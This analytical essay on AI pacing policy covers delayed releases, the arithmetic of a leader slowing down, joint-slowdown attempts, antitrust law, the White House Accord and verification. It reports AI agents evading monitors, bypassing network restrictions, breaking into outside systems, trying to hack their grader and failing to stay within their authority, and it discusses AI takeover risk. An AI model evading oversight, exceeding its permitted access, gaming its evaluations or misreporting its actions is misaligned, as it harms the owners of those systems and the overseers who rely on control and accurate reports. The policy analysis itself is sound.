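Some concerns remained after the delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that the model was less likely to break safety restrictions in ordinary tests. According to The Stack, OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll wanted developers to agree on common limits for this problem to avoid "races to the bottom".

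Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's limited first stage with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. But OpenAI planned to give all paying subscribers access within days, while Mythos stayed restricted for months. Google's first stage for Gemini 4 Argon lasted 13 days. Qi predicts short stages under strong competition. The OpenAI and Google releases fit this prediction, but Anthropic chose a long stage despite facing the same competition.

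OpenAI paused again on 25 September, five days after an AI agent bypassed network restrictions during training. This time the pause covered training, evaluation and some internal use of the newest models. The company would not restart the affected training run and planned a new one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI set no end date and expected to pause again, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

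Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Ayobami (2026), *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*). The model had been due in October (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so developers may well have dropped other models without the public finding out.

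Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to its first partners two days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, and Meta, Moonshot and Anthropic had all released flagship models by 9 November. OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out in mid-November, roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. OpenAI could accept this delay because GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch's index until 9 November.

### How much competition explains

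Compute and research largely determine when, to within a few months, a developer can release a model. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google needed much larger base models before it could release Gemini 4. Safety measures also use compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, so the same chips can do about 17% less of that work.

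Safety findings and government action caused most of the documented delays. These delays typically lasted from about a week, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to several weeks, for GPT-6 Astra. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total to failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release. These cases show that a developer can hold back a model in close competition, at least for a time.

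The evidence that pressure from rivals led developers to bring release dates forward is thinner and mostly older. It includes reports about Bard, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and testers' complaints about short deadlines. The public record is probably biased, because a company has more reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety than to admit that it skipped a week of tests to beat a competitor. Competition may also have its main effect much earlier, when a developer sets a schedule that gives outside testers only a few days.

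A stated safety reason may also be incomplete. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. Extra care made sense because published weights can't be recalled. But Moonshot had just released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to spend longer on its own model. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks late. Competition can delay a release as well as speed it up, because a developer gains little from launching a model that a rival has already beaten.

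## Whether a leader can afford to slow down alone

A developer with no rival close behind can stop making its models more capable for a while, use the time to make them safe, and still be first. Several plans for handling very powerful AI depend on this, but they differ on how much time is enough.

### How many months safety would take

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early argument in *The free world must prevail* that democracies need a healthy lead over China so that they can give up part of it for safety. They would do this while AI was rapidly improving itself, for example by delaying six months. A country two years ahead could do that and still lead by 18 months. He thought a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety", and he expected the United States to race in that case. But he also thought a lead of only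 months could be militarily decisive, and a government that believes this will be reluctant to give up even one month.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time political support would allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and action by the US government one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt put the risk of AI systems seizing control at 7% in the best case and 75% if developers made almost no dedicated effort to prevent it. All these figures are one researcher's judgements.

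The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in the summer of 2026, has a similar plan for a company one to 12 months ahead. TIMEWELL's *What Is AI 2040?* gives its name as "Burn the Lead". *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sets out the steps:

1. The company keeps building until its models could automate both AI research and safety research, given some further work.
2. It then stops raising their general capability and spends most of its lead on safety, with the models doing much of the work.
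3. Once it trusts the models enough, it lets them manage further development. It keeps a little of the lead, because they will need time to be careful too.

The plan delays the pause because a more capable model can do more safety research per month. But such a model can also do more damage if it has unintended goals. The planners accept some of this danger in exchange for a more productive pause, though they consider an AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan.

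Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think this delay would probably not prevent a takeover, and they would use the year to set up stronger rules.

| Proposal | Time available | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Lead of two years | Room for a delay of perhaps six months |
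| Greenblatt, international cooperation | Ten years | 7% risk of takeover |
| Greenblatt, leading company | Lead of two to nine months | Hurried safety work |
| *AI 2040*, leading company | Lead of one to 12 months | Takeover arguably still the likeliest outcome |
| Dean and Larsen | Delay of about one year | Most likely insufficient |

The United States led China by about five months in 2026, and the top American company has often been ahead by only weeks. Both leads are short by the standards of these plans.

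Making the leader's models safe also doesn't make the follower's models safe. If the follower will have a dangerous system a few months later, the leader has to act before then. *AI 2040* lists several options, including sharing the safety methods with competitors, staying permanently ahead of them, restricting them by law and sabotaging them. Sharing the methods works only if they take so little time and money that a hurried competitor will use them.

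### The arithmetic of slowing down

Take the leader's former speed as 1, so that it used to make one month of progress per month. If it slows down and the follower doesn't, two formulas give the result:

time until the follower draws level = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's new speed)

time gained = time until the follower draws level × (1 − leader's new speed)

If a leader seven months ahead slows to half speed and the follower moves at the leader's former speed, the follower catches up after 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken seven months at full speed, so slowing down gives it seven extra months for safety work.

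The leader gains the same amount of time however sharply it slows down. If it stops completely, the follower draws level after seven months. If it cuts its speed by a tenth, the follower takes 70 months to draw level. In both cases the leader gains seven months in total, and it can choose when to use them.

This limit disappears if the follower depends on the leader. A follower that copies everything with a seven-month delay stays seven months behind, whatever the leader's speed. A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose the follower's own research supplies three quarters of its initial speed and copying supplies the rest, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower now needs about 19 months to draw level, and the leader gains almost ten months.

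A leader that can do research twice as fast as its follower is also in a much better position, because it can slow to half speed and still match the follower's pace. It keeps its lead and frees half a month of research time every month.

| Leader's situation, at half speed | Follower draws level after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months ahead of an independent follower | 14 months | 7 months |
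| One month ahead of an independent follower | 2 months | 1 month |
| Seven months ahead of a follower that copies in part | 19 months | 10 months |
| Seven months ahead of a follower that only copies | Never | No fixed limit |
| Seven months ahead, with twice the follower's research speed | Never | No fixed limit |

A policymaker can't tell which row applies from the measured lag between China and the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect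 an American slowdown to slow China too.

A slowdown in American research would reduce what China gets from the United States through distillation and stolen methods, but smuggled chips would work just as well as before.

### Forethought's case for pacing

Parrack argued in October 2026 that the United States can accept the consequences of pacing, by which he means running research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI. He assumes that pacing has safety benefits and considers only its effect on national security.

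Parrack thinks a steadier pace might help OpenAI avoid setbacks without slowing it down overall, just as a runner who paces herself may finish a long race sooner than one who sprints. Failed runs and pauses had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Besides Hugging Face, its agents had broken into an Australian Medicare statistics portal over the summer, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour.

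A developer can slow down mildly without falling behind if the slower pace prevents setbacks. One that loses two months a year to setbacks makes ten months of progress, and it would make the same progress at 83% of full speed with no setbacks. At half speed, a developer would break even only if it had been losing six months a year to haste, which is more than OpenAI appears to have lost.

Parrack also thinks developers need time, and probably government help, to protect themselves against theft. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a cybersecurity startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. If a startup can do this, a state probably can too. The theft of an automated researcher would leave the American developers, in Harjas's words, "with no lead to burn on safety and alignment". Slowing down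 limits what there is to steal while developers work on security, though it doesn't secure anything by itself.

Parrack mainly argues that the American advantage is in compute, not a lead of months. He estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research 1.9 times as fast, so it could match the Chinese developer's pace with 29% of its own research compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. The United States could also run nine times as many AI workers as China in the economy and the armed forces, even if their models were equally good.

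Scott Alexander made an earlier version of this argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he put the American advantage in compute at ten to one. However, he was defending a much milder policy. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a partly sympathetic reply, he assumed that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2% to training costs. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, losing 2% of compute sets research back about four days a year, while halving research speed sets it back six months a year.

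China's lag has not grown as would be expected if the leader's research were 1.9 times as fast. If copying is the reason, the leader would lose little by slowing down. If Chinese developers instead have more chips than the estimates count, or use them better, the leader can slow down only a little before losing its lead, and the calculation that ends after 14 months is more accurate.

### Three ways the argument could fail

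Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a developer with a fifth of the American total would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. The American developer's research would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

He answers worries about numbers by arguing that the United States could match China's research and still have far more compute left. If China put half its compute into a pooled research project and American developers together matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses. If five American developers each matched the Chinese project separately, it would have 13 times as much left. China's pooling would therefore only slightly reduce the American advantage in using AI, but it would remove most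 of the advantage in developing it.

Export controls could also fail. In Rhodium Group's least favourable case for 2030, the American advantage in compute is half what the group expects for 2027. Halving Parrack's ratio of 3.5 has about the same effect as China pooling its compute: the leading American developer's research would again be about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese rival's. If China pooled its compute and the controls also failed, the American developer would be slightly slower than the Chinese project even without pacing. Pacing is therefore risky without working export controls, which may be why Amodei asks for both.

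The United States might also lose its lead by accident. Measured lags are uncertain by months, so a leader that planned to give up a four-month lead might have had only three months to give. If the American advantage in compute is real, the leader could return to full speed and pull ahead again. At 1.9 times the follower's speed, it would regain three months of the follower's progress in a little over three months. But Aschenbrenner fears that whoever is ahead at the decisive moment could stay ahead permanently, in which case a leader that had fallen behind by then could not recover.

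The failure of export controls seems the most serious of these dangers, because it would weaken the American position in both research and use. It is also the danger the US government can do the most about.

### "A gift to China"

Opponents of a slowdown object to giving up any of the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win the AI race: supplying the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections before release and an owner's ability to withdraw a faulty model are hard to combine with weights that anyone can download. Meanwhile, people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

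Leavy has a point about open weights. But China took its lead in downloads while American developers were going as fast as they could, so speed at the frontier evidently doesn't prevent this. Parrack's kind of pacing would also leave developers free to publish older or smaller models. On superintelligence, Leavy is right if Chinese developers would keep their present speed without American models to learn from, but nobody has established that they would.

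### Why a company's lead is harder to spend

A company has a much shorter lead to give up than a country does. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI in November lasted at most eight days. If Anthropic had slowed to half speed while OpenAI continued at Anthropic's former speed, the lead would have lasted at most 16 days, giving Anthropic eight extra days.

The arguments that a leading country could slow down without losing its lead mostly don't apply to competition between American companies. Anthropic does not have nine times the compute of OpenAI or Google. Its rivals do their own frontier research, so they would not slow down much if Anthropic gave them less to copy.

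A developer is also more likely to lose customers if it slows down alone than if its rivals slow down too. If a rule slowed every American developer, a New York bank that wanted a better model would have to wait or buy a Chinese one, which would probably be weaker. If only Anthropic slowed down, the bank could buy from OpenAI, and Anthropic would still owe money on its compute contracts. A pause of a few months could then set Anthropic back by far more than a few months of progress.

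Slowing down alone also reduces risk less than a slowdown by all developers would, because rivals' models still arrive when they would have anyway. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers achieved only about a quarter of the risk reduction of a common rule. *AI 2040* discusses the option of a company letting its rivals overtake it and putting all its resources into safety methods for whichever developer leads, but calls it doubtful that any chief executive would agree. The new leader also might not use the methods.

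### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei supports his statement that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" by linking to a post he wrote in October in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin had listed actions that made Anthropic look like a company trying to win the race, such as huge compute deals, a chip-design team and changes to its safety commitments.

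*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money. They include refusing Chinese-controlled customers and imposing strict biological safeguards, which competitors use as a selling point against Anthropic. The decision most relevant to a lead was to delay the public release of Mythos-class models. Anthropic had these models in February but did not offer them to the general public until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

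Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index in June. OpenAI had first come within a point of that score on 23 April, roughly two months after the February model. If that model was about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic could plausibly have held first place for most of the spring by releasing it in February.

Anthropic's sacrifice was limited, though. It gave up sales and publicity, but a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. Its revenue also grew by 144% in the second quarter, even though the public had no access to the model for most of that time. Revenue might have grown faster with a release in February, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

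The delay improved safety somewhat by giving selected partners four months to find and repair flaws before the general public got a model of this class. But the protection was temporary. In October Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

One good example does not establish Amodei's claim that Anthropic did this "at many points". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with acting well "at substantial cost" on some occasions and finds it deeply disappointing on others. By the same standard, OpenAI has made sacrifices too, since it delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

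Anthropic's latest delay is a better test, because OpenAI had already matched its public scores. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company's next model would come out in January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, he called the six-week delay "very substantial", and more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. At the recent rate of progress, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, enough to lose first place in a close contest. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, but they evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

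## Attempts to slow down together

If every frontier developer slowed down at once, none would lose customers to a faster rival. In 2026, employees and chief executives at several developers endorsed this idea, which had come mostly from outside critics. By December they had agreed on some ways to check each other's safety work, but not on how fast to develop AI.

### The employees' letter

In late July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta staff, and the total reached 1,171 a day later. Senior signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

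The signatories feared that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to deliberately slow all developers down.

The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the letter, whose signatories wanted the option of slowing down. Someone who thought the present speed was fine could also sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he would like developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, said Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among the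 industry leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay

Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face during a test. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

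Amodei gave no calculation for this forecast. The incident also doesn't prove that developers must slow down, since OpenAI could have just isolated its tests better in response. Amodei argues for slowing down because researchers now have something useful to do with the time. In 2023, when others called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Today's models show such behaviour, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

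He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
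3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, AI evaluators depend on the company's invitation. Anthropic offers its evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That right is weaker if the company can remove confidential details, as it did with most of the evidence METR found most informative in its autumn assessment.

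### How the other developers responded

Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Two days later he added that the company would not wait for legislation or permission to coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*, reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman said the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development.

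Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk promised nothing specific in that post. He has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success as well as Grok's, because SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic.

Google, Meta and the other three American developers made their commitments at the White House on 29 September. The commitments cover safety checks but not the speed of development. By that date, only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give evaluators employee-like access.

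### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to release better models for six months, customers would wait longer for improvements than they would under competition, and neither company would need to cut its prices in response to the other's next launch. Two car makers that agreed to build fewer cars would harm buyers in much the same way.

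Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se and accept no justification for them. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Another Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, by contrast, doesn't keep any product off the market.

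Even the rule of reason might not protect a pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept the harm of competition itself as a defence. Developers defending a joint pause would have to make a similar argument.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. Governments would only need to permit the talks, not take part in them. The European Union could not easily grant a similar waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. Its only informal protection for standards that competitors set together covers sustainability. An American waiver would leave developers exposed to those rules in the EU, a large market where they sell the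 same models.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Such statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because American courts usually require more than similar behaviour to infer one. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even informal talks.

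In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, developers would know which talks the government is unlikely to challenge, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue. Altman's approach, in which each company decides on its own to slow down, largely avoids the legal problem but leaves each company free to speed up again when a rival does. A law that set the same limit for everyone would solve both problems, because developers would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

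### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised:

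1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

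The first layer covers the kind of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. It also applies before release, when a model can already do harm. But the outside auditor could have much less access than an embedded evaluator, and the companies don't have to publish the results. The companies face no penalty for breaking their promises, although they wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

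Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

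None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models. In Gan's model, the Accord therefore leaves each developer's gain from speeding up unchanged. Developers would also respond to better safety research by going faster, as they do to larger safety budgets. If the audits made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would then prevent less harm, so developers would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute. This would cancel about a quarter of the safety gain, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 66%.

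The model shows an omission, though it does not measure how well the audits would work. Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its speed.

### Anthropic's bill and the November proposals

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, responded to the September essay by calling for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe. A confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was milder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent risk of catastrophe, and evaluators would not have needed a licence.

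Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording for this was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The bill's requirement of an imminent risk is hard to reconcile with Amodei's case for pacing, which is about what models might be able to do in six to 12 months. By the time the government could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, the chance to slow down would have passed.

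On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three would mainly help outsiders see what developers are doing, while the last two would slow developers down.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. Anthropic's wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

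A 14-day wait doesn't delay research by 14 days, because the company can keep using its previous model:

time lost = waiting period × (1 − research speed with old model ÷ research speed with new model)

| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 25% faster | Time lost if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
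| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's offer is far too small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that the driver must stop but Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would delay the critical level by only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months at most, and by half that if the new models only doubled the speed of research.

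Amodei called the 14 days a "first small step". But he also says researchers could use an extra year or two, and only the longest version of his proposed law comes close to providing that.

### Agreements between countries

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement leaves out the two leading countries and two of the five American frontier developers.

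The United States and China have a more limited arrangement. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline could help one government explain that an AI system has attacked the other country's computers by accident. It doesn't limit what either country builds or require either to allow inspections.

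The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal of further cooperation in early October, soon after his summit with Xi Jinping. For now, the hotline is almost the only progress on Amodei's third step.

### What an outsider could verify

Developers and researchers have suggested limiting the compute used for capability research, requiring safety cases before large training runs, and restricting automated research. Such rules are of little use if companies can break them unnoticed. Gan points out that even under a common rule, a developer that secretly moves ahead improves its chances of winning.

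| Limit | What an outsider could check | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | The number of chips, and their use if the company opens its records | Disguise research as work for customers, or use undeclared chips |
| Safety case before training | Whether the case exists and whether its evidence is convincing | Leave out bad results, or divide a large run into smaller ones |
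| Waiting period for automated research | Which model did which work, but only from internal records | Use an unfinished version before the wait begins, or describe capability work as safety research |

Compute is the easiest of these to check, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Outsiders can estimate a company's supply of chips without its help, but they can't see whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The job records Dean and Larsen propose could show this accurately enough to detect a large cut in research. But a company under a compute cap can still advance through better methods, and in Gan's model a moderate cap would delay progress only a little.

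Demanding a safety case is easier than judging one, because an evaluator has to decide whether the argument is sound. The requirement also sets no particular pace, since it delays a company only until it can make a convincing case. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. OpenAI writes its own safety cases without any such cap.

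The waiting period is the hardest to verify from outside. Anthropic's 14 days begin when it finishes training a model, but an unfinished version may already be useful for research. The company also has to decide whether work is meant to improve capability or safety, and much research does both. An embedded evaluator could look at the records of what each model did, but with AI doing much of the work, there would be far too many records for a small team to read. Evaluators would have to rely on samples and on the company's own monitoring.

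All three limits therefore work better with evaluators inside the company, which is why Amodei makes such evaluators his first step. Inspection is much harder to arrange between countries. Satellite images can show a new data centre in China or Virginia, but inspectors would need access to its computers to learn what it is used for, and each government would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

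### Objections to pacing

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to freeze the competition while it is ahead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's case would "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The suspicion has some basis, because if all developers halved their speed, the leader would keep its advantage for twice as long.

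When Amodei published his essay in September, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the public record, so he was not asking rivals to preserve a ranking that Anthropic led. Anthropic may have had a stronger model internally, though, and its revenue was growing faster. Anthropic's version of the waiting period would also constrain the leader most, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A follower could keep using any model that only caught up.

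David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions address concerns about startups better than concerns about Google or OpenAI, which would have to follow the same rules as Anthropic.

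Other critics think companies should not police themselves at all. The Accord is open to this objection because its signatories run the controls, arrange the audits and plan to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could also raise antitrust concerns. Amodei partly agrees and wants the law to back up voluntary promises, but the leaked bill showed that the effect of such a law depends heavily on its details. A company that helps write the rules can support regulation in general and still ask for a version that seldom stops it from releasing a model.

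Another objection is that China would not comply. The first two steps don't require its cooperation, although how long the United States could slow down alone depends on whether its lead would survive. The objection is serious for the third step, because neither government could easily detect a hidden project. But the United States has not seriously offered China a mutual limit on speed, so China's unwillingness is still a prediction. China could also reasonably doubt an American promise while Trump says that whoever wins AI wins.

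### What has slowed by December 2026

Individual projects have slowed, but the frontier as a whole has not. OpenAI paused some of its training in July and again in September, delayed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1. Anthropic has postponed work on its next model by at least six weeks, but accounts differ on what was delayed. Constantin reported that the model would be delayed until January, while Parekh writes that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first phase of training, from November to January. If Parekh is right, the delay slows development as well as release.

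Each company made these decisions alone. No two developers have announced a common limit on research, and Congress has not passed one. The employees asked for tools to control the pace of development across all frontier companies, but the most concrete result so far is that two companies have agreed to give outside evaluators access.

Public models have kept improving at least as fast as before. Between GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September and Claude Fable 5.2's on 9 November, the highest score on Epoch's index rose by 5 points, compared with about 2.6 at the usual rate of 14 points a year. A single release can easily produce a jump of that size, and developers had probably done much of the work before Amodei's essay. The first 14-day wait will begin only when Anthropic finishes training its next frontier model.
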